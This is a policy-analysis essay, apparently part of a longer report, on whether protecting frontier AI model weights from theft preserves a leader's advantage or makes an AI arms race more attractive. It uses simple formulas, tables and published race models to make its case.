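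The clearest difference from the story is that no theft of a frontier model has become public, so there has been no shock like the one that brings military and intelligence personnel into OpenBrain's security team.

### How long a leader has a model to itself

A simple formula shows when theft matters. Suppose a leader has just finished a model, and its rival would need another L months to build an equally good one. A thief working for the rival steals the weights after t months, and the rival needs d more months to put them to use. The leader then has the model to itself for whichever is shorter:

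exclusive use = min(L, t + d)

If the leader is 12 months ahead and a rival steals its model after one month, then needs two more months to get it running, the leader has exclusive use for three months instead of 12. If the lead is only three months, the leader keeps all of it despite the same theft, and the rival gains nothing because its own model is ready at the same time as the stolen one.

So theft does the most damage to the largest leads. A company with the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for could lose 21 months of it, while a company only a few months ahead has little lead to lose.

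The leader doesn't know whether a theft will happen. If its probability is p, the average period of exclusive use is:

(1 − p) × L + p × min(L, t + d)

The table keeps t at one month and d at two.

| Lead | No theft | 20% chance of theft | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5.4 months | 4.5 months | 3.6 months |
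| 12 months | 12 months | 10.2 months | 7.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 19.8 months | 13.5 months | 7.2 months |

These averages are a poor guide to planning. A leader with a 12-month lead and a 50% risk of theft will have a lead of either 12 months or three, not the average of 7.5, and if the theft is secret, it may not know which.

Assuming the same probability of theft for every length of lead also overstates the value of long leads, because a longer lead gives thieves more time. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the model each month and then needs two months to put it to use. A 12-month lead then provides about 8.5 months of exclusive use on average. A 24-month lead provides about 11, so the second year adds only two and a half months. The average can't rise above 12 months, however long the lead, unless security improves.

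The formula assumes the stolen model is fully useful once it is running, even if the thief can run only a few copies. It leaves out what the leader does after discovering a theft, and the possibility that a third country steals the model too. It also leaves out the possibility that strict security slows the leader's research and so reduces L, although Aschenbrenner thinks a 10% slowdown would be well worth accepting. Finally, it treats all months alike, which would be a serious mistake if AI were making research 25 times as fast.

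### What the leader keeps

A leader can lose exclusive use of a model and still be ahead. In the 12-month example, the thief starts using the stolen model three months after the leader finished it, so the thief is three months behind. The leader has spent those months working on its next model. It may also have more chips and better methods, as the United States did in the story. Whether the gap then grows or shrinks depends on how fast each side improves.

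| Thief's pace compared with the leader's | What happens to the three-month gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | It grows back to 12 months after a year and a half |
| 90% | It grows back to 12 months after seven and a half years |
| 100% | It stays at three months |
| 125% | The thief overtakes the leader after a year |

If the thief is much slower than the leader, one theft temporarily reduces the leader's lead. This is the likely outcome when a country with few chips steals an ordinary model, provided the leader can protect its later models. If the two are almost equally fast, the reduction is nearly permanent.

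A stolen model that can do AI research changes the thief's pace as well as its position. In Dean's figures, DeepCent's AI makes its algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast in December 2026. By August 2027, with Agent-2, the speedup is 10 times, against OpenBrain's 25, so DeepCent is working at 40% of OpenBrain's pace. With its December speedup, it would have been working at 6%. Agent-2 keeps DeepCent in the race, though the theft can't account for the whole difference, because DeepCent would surely have improved its own models in the meantime.

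Aschenbrenner's claim that any American lead would vanish after such a theft is too strong as a general rule, because the thief would also need chips to run thousands of automated researchers and more chips for their experiments. A thief that had those chips could erase the lead even if it had been years behind.

### When drawing level is enough

Some people accept that secrets will leak and expect the United States to stay slightly ahead by moving faster. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner replies that a rival with an equal model could still overtake it. He argues that China could build larger data centres because it can supply the electricity more easily, and that it might take fewer precautions. Either advantage would put China in the last row of the table, where the thief starts behind but ends up ahead.

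The evidence since 2024 partly supports the point about building. China is still very good at adding power stations, but it is short of chips for its data centres. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Unless China gets many more foreign chips or makes its own much faster, it will probably struggle to match the American pace, even with American weights.

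The point about caution is stronger, because it doesn't require China to have more of anything. Suppose the leader in the 12-month example pauses for six months to make its systems safer, while its rival works at half the leader's normal pace. Without a theft, the rival closes three months of the gap and is still nine months behind. If stealing the model had already cut the gap to three months, the rival draws level. If the theft was secret, the leader would have paused believing it would still be nine months ahead afterwards.

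This complicates Amodei's idea of using up a buffer. Export controls might create the buffer, but the leader needs to know how much is left before deciding to slow down.

### Leads that leak without a theft

Arbel and Tokson think people who want to race overrate the value of a lead in AI, whether or not anyone steals the weights. Knowledge about AI spreads through published papers, hired researchers and distillation. Sometimes a company reveals the most valuable information by releasing a product. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods. But competitors could see that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

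If a lead typically lasts four months, weight security can't add much to it. In the formula, a theft with the same timing as before would cut exclusive use from four months to three.

Amodei had explained R1 differently. Companies had only just begun to train models to reason, he wrote, and were still spending little on it, so several could produce good results cheaply. He expected this to end as spending rose into the billions. In late 2026, the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, was still only a few months. This is some evidence against his prediction, but the gap may be wider for unreleased models.

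Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on huge investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge. These examples fit Amodei's preference for controlling chips, since a rival can't copy a chip factory by downloading a file. They also suggest that a durable lead is more likely to come from equipment than from any particular model.

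They also doubt that AI improving itself would make a lead permanent. In the past, each improvement in AI models has taken much more computing power than the one before, and they expect chips and electricity to eventually limit progress. A rival that started the same process later could then catch up. They may be right about the long run, but a lead of only a year or two could matter a great deal if research sped up as much as Kokotajlo's team imagined.

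### What the winner does next

*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), by the pseudonymous American writer Gwern, asks what a country would do after winning. In its scenario, the United States builds human-level AI a year before China does. China sees that it is possible and starts a crash programme, helped by whatever it can borrow, steal or imitate. The United States could use its year to sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking, seek international approval for air strikes on them, share the technology to buy China off, or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that people who favour a race have chosen any of these, or could be sure that a government would carry out their choice.

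Gwern cites the atomic bomb as a warning. By building it, the United States ensured that other countries would want one. Its four-year monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about the word "race", which suggests a finish line that AI doesn't have. They argue that the only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival or otherwise stop it from ever doing AI research again, which would be a moral and political catastrophe. They also fear that talk of a race will produce one, because each country will see the other's preparations as a threat. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, goes further and argues that trying to beat China to human-level AI is against America's own security interests.

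Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and describes a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI. It thinks China would be more willing to talk about safety if the United States were far ahead. Aschenbrenner's planned deal is a more specific answer to Gwern, but it works only if China believes it has lost. If the Chinese government had already stolen the leading model, or expected to steal the next one, it would have less reason to accept the deal.

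How much a leader loses to a theft depends on what it wanted the lead for. In the example above, a leader with a 12-month lead would still have three months alone with its model. If the model is good at hacking, that would give defenders time to repair a lot of software, but it would not cover a six-month pause for safety research. A leader that hoped to stay dominant for decades would have to prevent its rivals from stealing any important model it built in that time.

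## Whether better security makes racing more attractive

If secure weights make a lead last longer, they also make it more worth having. Some people who discuss AI safety online have concluded that protecting the weights would therefore give governments more reason to race, because a government gains little by winning if it expects a rival to steal the winning model.

### How theft could discourage a race

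Peter Jordan argues in *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that better security could make racing more attractive. He compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If nobody could steal one, the first company or country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a huge incentive to get there first. The real world is somewhere in between, and Jordan suspects that each improvement in security moves it toward the second extreme.

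Better security also makes losing the race worse. A country that can steal the winner's model will soon have an equal one, so it can tolerate losing. If it can't steal the model, it may be at its rival's mercy for years.

A formula in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect could be, although it was not designed for theft. The leader pays the development cost I and gets most of the project's value V, while the follower pays nothing and gets a share S. If q is the chance that the AI works safely, leading is better than following only when:

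(1 − S) × q × V − I > S × q × V

or, rearranged:

V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × q)

The harm from a disaster drops out because it is the same for both. Suppose development costs $100 billion and q is 80%. If the follower gets 10% of the value, the project has to be worth about $156 billion before anyone would rush to be first. If theft raises the follower's share to 40%, the project has to be worth $625 billion, and at 50% no one would rush to be first, whatever the project is worth.

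### Whether the premises hold

For better security to make racing more attractive in practice, developers and governments would have to be slowing down because they expect theft and care mainly about being ahead of their rivals.

Many specialists expect theft, including most of those who answered Dean's workshop survey, but investors don't act as though it would ruin them. Jordan admits to being puzzled by this. If the argument were right, nobody should pay to develop AGI while security is this weak, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion to do so in its latest funding round.

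The most likely explanation is that companies and governments lose different things in a theft. A company earns its money from customers, and a foreign intelligence service that runs a stolen copy in secret doesn't take any customers away. The theft could wipe out the country's lead while barely affecting the company's revenue. Investors may also expect security to improve before the most valuable models arrive, or may not have thought much about it.

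Jordan finds it equally mysterious that anyone invests in open models. These models are a useful test because a company that publishes its weights has no protection against rivals copying them. Moonshot built a stronger model after publishing Kimi K3. Knowing that rivals will get the weights evidently does little to deter investment, at least by a company that is trying to catch up.

The argument fits governments better, since they care more about relative power. But a government might still want a powerful model for its own economy or its own hackers, even if others have it too. It might also expect to steal from its rival without losing its own weights, in which case its rival's weak security helps it. And it can't be sure that a theft will succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI might help developers block such attacks reliably, if it turns out to favour defenders over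 attackers.

Even a government that is sure its model will be stolen has alternatives to slowing down. It could tighten security, as Aschenbrenner wants, or build more data centres, which a thief can't copy. It could also hurry to use each model before the theft. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the theft in *AI 2027* sets off a sprint to copy and scale up the stolen system. That outcome is at least as plausible as both sides relaxing after a theft.

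### When strong security arrives

Jordan's two extremes leave out timing. A company might lose a model to a foreign state before the company's own government steps in to protect later ones, as in *AI 2027*. If the company had built that model for commercial reasons, weak security would not have discouraged it from doing so. The rival would have received a large boost just before security improved, and the leader would have to race to stay ahead, using models the rival could no longer steal.

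Suppose the leader has a model that can do most AI research, and needs eight months at full speed to turn it into superintelligence. Its rival has a fifth as much computing power, so with the same model it would probably need 40 months. But the leader can't be certain, and thinks the rival might do it in five months.

If the rival has stolen the model, a cautious leader has to plan on having only those five months, and it would finish too late even if it skipped every precaution. Without a theft, if the rival needs at least another 12 months to build an equal model, the leader has 17 months. It could spend nine of them on safety work or negotiations and still finish in time. In this example, the theft does harm because the leader fears the worst case. At the most likely pace, the rival would be nearly three years behind with or without the theft.

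Earlier security would have avoided this. A government might instead stop development until its defences were ready, which would give everyone a pause they would not otherwise have had. But the pause might come too early to help much in studying the most dangerous systems, and a government in a hurry might not pause at all.

### The first race model

Mathematical models of technology races are relevant to both sides of this dispute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

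A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The risk depends on what the teams know. These are the results of the formulas for two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2:

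| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

Teams that know only their own capability cut corners on safety when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its capability advantage divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind.

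This model leaves out theft because it assumes that capabilities never change and that only the winner gets an AI. One could add theft by relaxing either assumption, but the two changes have opposite effects on the chance of disaster. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.6 and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the rival steals an earlier AI model during the race and narrows the gap to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If both sides instead expect the loser to steal the finished AI, losing is less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. A fall in enmity to 0.6 would raise the leader's safety level to 1 and remove the risk.

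So the insecurity argument is about theft of the final prize, and the objection about timing is about theft along the way. Weak security would normally allow both. If a series of thefts halved both the gap and the enmity, the leader would be exactly as careful as before.

### Luck, spying and careless losers

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes two assumptions of this model. The Centre for the Governance of AI hosted an early draft that described the work as a study of information hazards (knowledge that does harm by spreading).

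The first change lets luck affect the result. How much a small advantage matters depends on the race's decisiveness. A team that is 0.2 ahead after subtracting its precautions wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88% of the time at 10. More decisive races are generally more dangerous because cutting corners helps more. Knowing the rival's capability raises the risk only in very decisive races. In the main example, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, at which the same advantage wins about 77% of the time. Below that, it is safer for the two sides to know where they stand, since one of them often finds that it is too far behind for cutting corners to help.

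Their historical cases suggest that knowing more about a rival can either calm a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Better spying might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 intensified competition because it showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind.

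Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a world in which espionage makes secrecy impossible as one where both sides' capabilities are known. This accounts for what spies learn about a rival's capability, but not for anything they steal. They do not model spying that speeds up the weaker side, as it did for the Soviet bomb, and leave it to future research.

Their second change lets the loser cause a disaster too, which brings the model closer to a world where a thief runs its own copy. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions no longer determine whether everyone is safe. Both sides invest up to 45% less in safety if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, in the version where neither side knows its capability and enmity is 0.9.

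### Models in which companies can slow down

The best formal support for the insecurity argument comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In its model, three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to that goal. A company that reaches it earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the companies ruins all three.

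| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Arriving early makes no difference to the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Every company shares its findings at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions, taken mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The comparison between rows is more informative. When nobody can get ahead, the companies have almost no reason to hurry, as the insecurity argument predicts.

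However, theft only loosely resembles the sharing in the last row. Gan assumes that every finding reaches every company immediately, and warns that delays or private research would restore part of the contest. A thief takes a model, perhaps without the owner knowing when, and shares nothing in return. The calculation also omits what companies earn from customers during the race, which is probably the main reason they invest despite weak security.

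Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that close rivals can act cautiously. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, and firms that are level can pause together. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. This suggests that a theft that brought two rivals level could lead to a joint pause, provided that both took the danger seriously and could see what the other was doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pauses are harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while.

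### Knowing what a rival has without taking it

This suggests another objection to strong security. A government that can't get into its rival's systems may think the rival's model is far better than it is, and race to match it. States have eased similar fears about nuclear weapons by inspecting and counting each other's warheads. Unlike an inspector, a spy who steals a model to find out how good it is also acquires the model.

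Governments can try to get the information without stealing the weights. Under the *ai 2040 transparency plan*, part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, each government would be able to see how the other uses its computing power, ordinary customers would keep access to the best models, and the weights would be secure against hostile states. But a government testing its rival's hosted model can't easily tell whether it is the rival's best one, or whether the rival has deliberately weakened it.

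More openness doesn't always help, either. *Racing to Ruin*, an analysis by MIT and Columbia researchers summarised in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), examines two firms deciding whether to stop racing. If each firm can quickly detect that the other has stopped, it is tempted to wait and stop second. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can therefore break up an agreement to stop early, but much faster detection restores it. With too little trust, they race to disaster however fast detection is.

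### Weighing the argument

Weak security also puts dangerous models in more hands, whatever its effect on the incentive to race. Jordan concedes that the case for security is much stronger for someone who worries mainly about misuse. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* says leaked weights would greatly speed up secret projects, though it doesn't consider this "necessarily fatal" to an agreement.

Theft can also lead a state to use a dangerous technology it would otherwise have avoided, because stealing the weights is a quick way to catch up with the leader. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker one doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

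A careful leader also loses time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a follower six months behind would need to catch a leader that has paused. It takes 12 months in the main example, where most of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. It would take 4.4 months if the follower had as much computing power as the leader. An agreement to pause is workable in the main example only while each side would have about seven months to react to cheating. Slowing the spread of knowledge lengthens that period. A theft that closed much of the gap at once would presumably shorten it, though the calculation doesn't cover stolen weights.

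The insecurity argument is right that two governments would have less reason to race if they wanted AI only to dominate each other and were equally sure that their models would be stolen. Nobody has shown that any government or company has slowed down for this reason, and the money invested in poorly protected companies suggests that the effect on them is small. The harm from extra copies is more certain, especially for models that could help a small group kill many people. The case for protecting dangerous weights is therefore fairly strong, and strongest for doing so before the first model that can automate AI research is built. It is weaker if the only likely thief is a cautious great power.

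A government that wants to reassure its rival by giving up part of its lead can do so deliberately. For instance, it can choose when to offer the rival access to a hosted model with safeguards.
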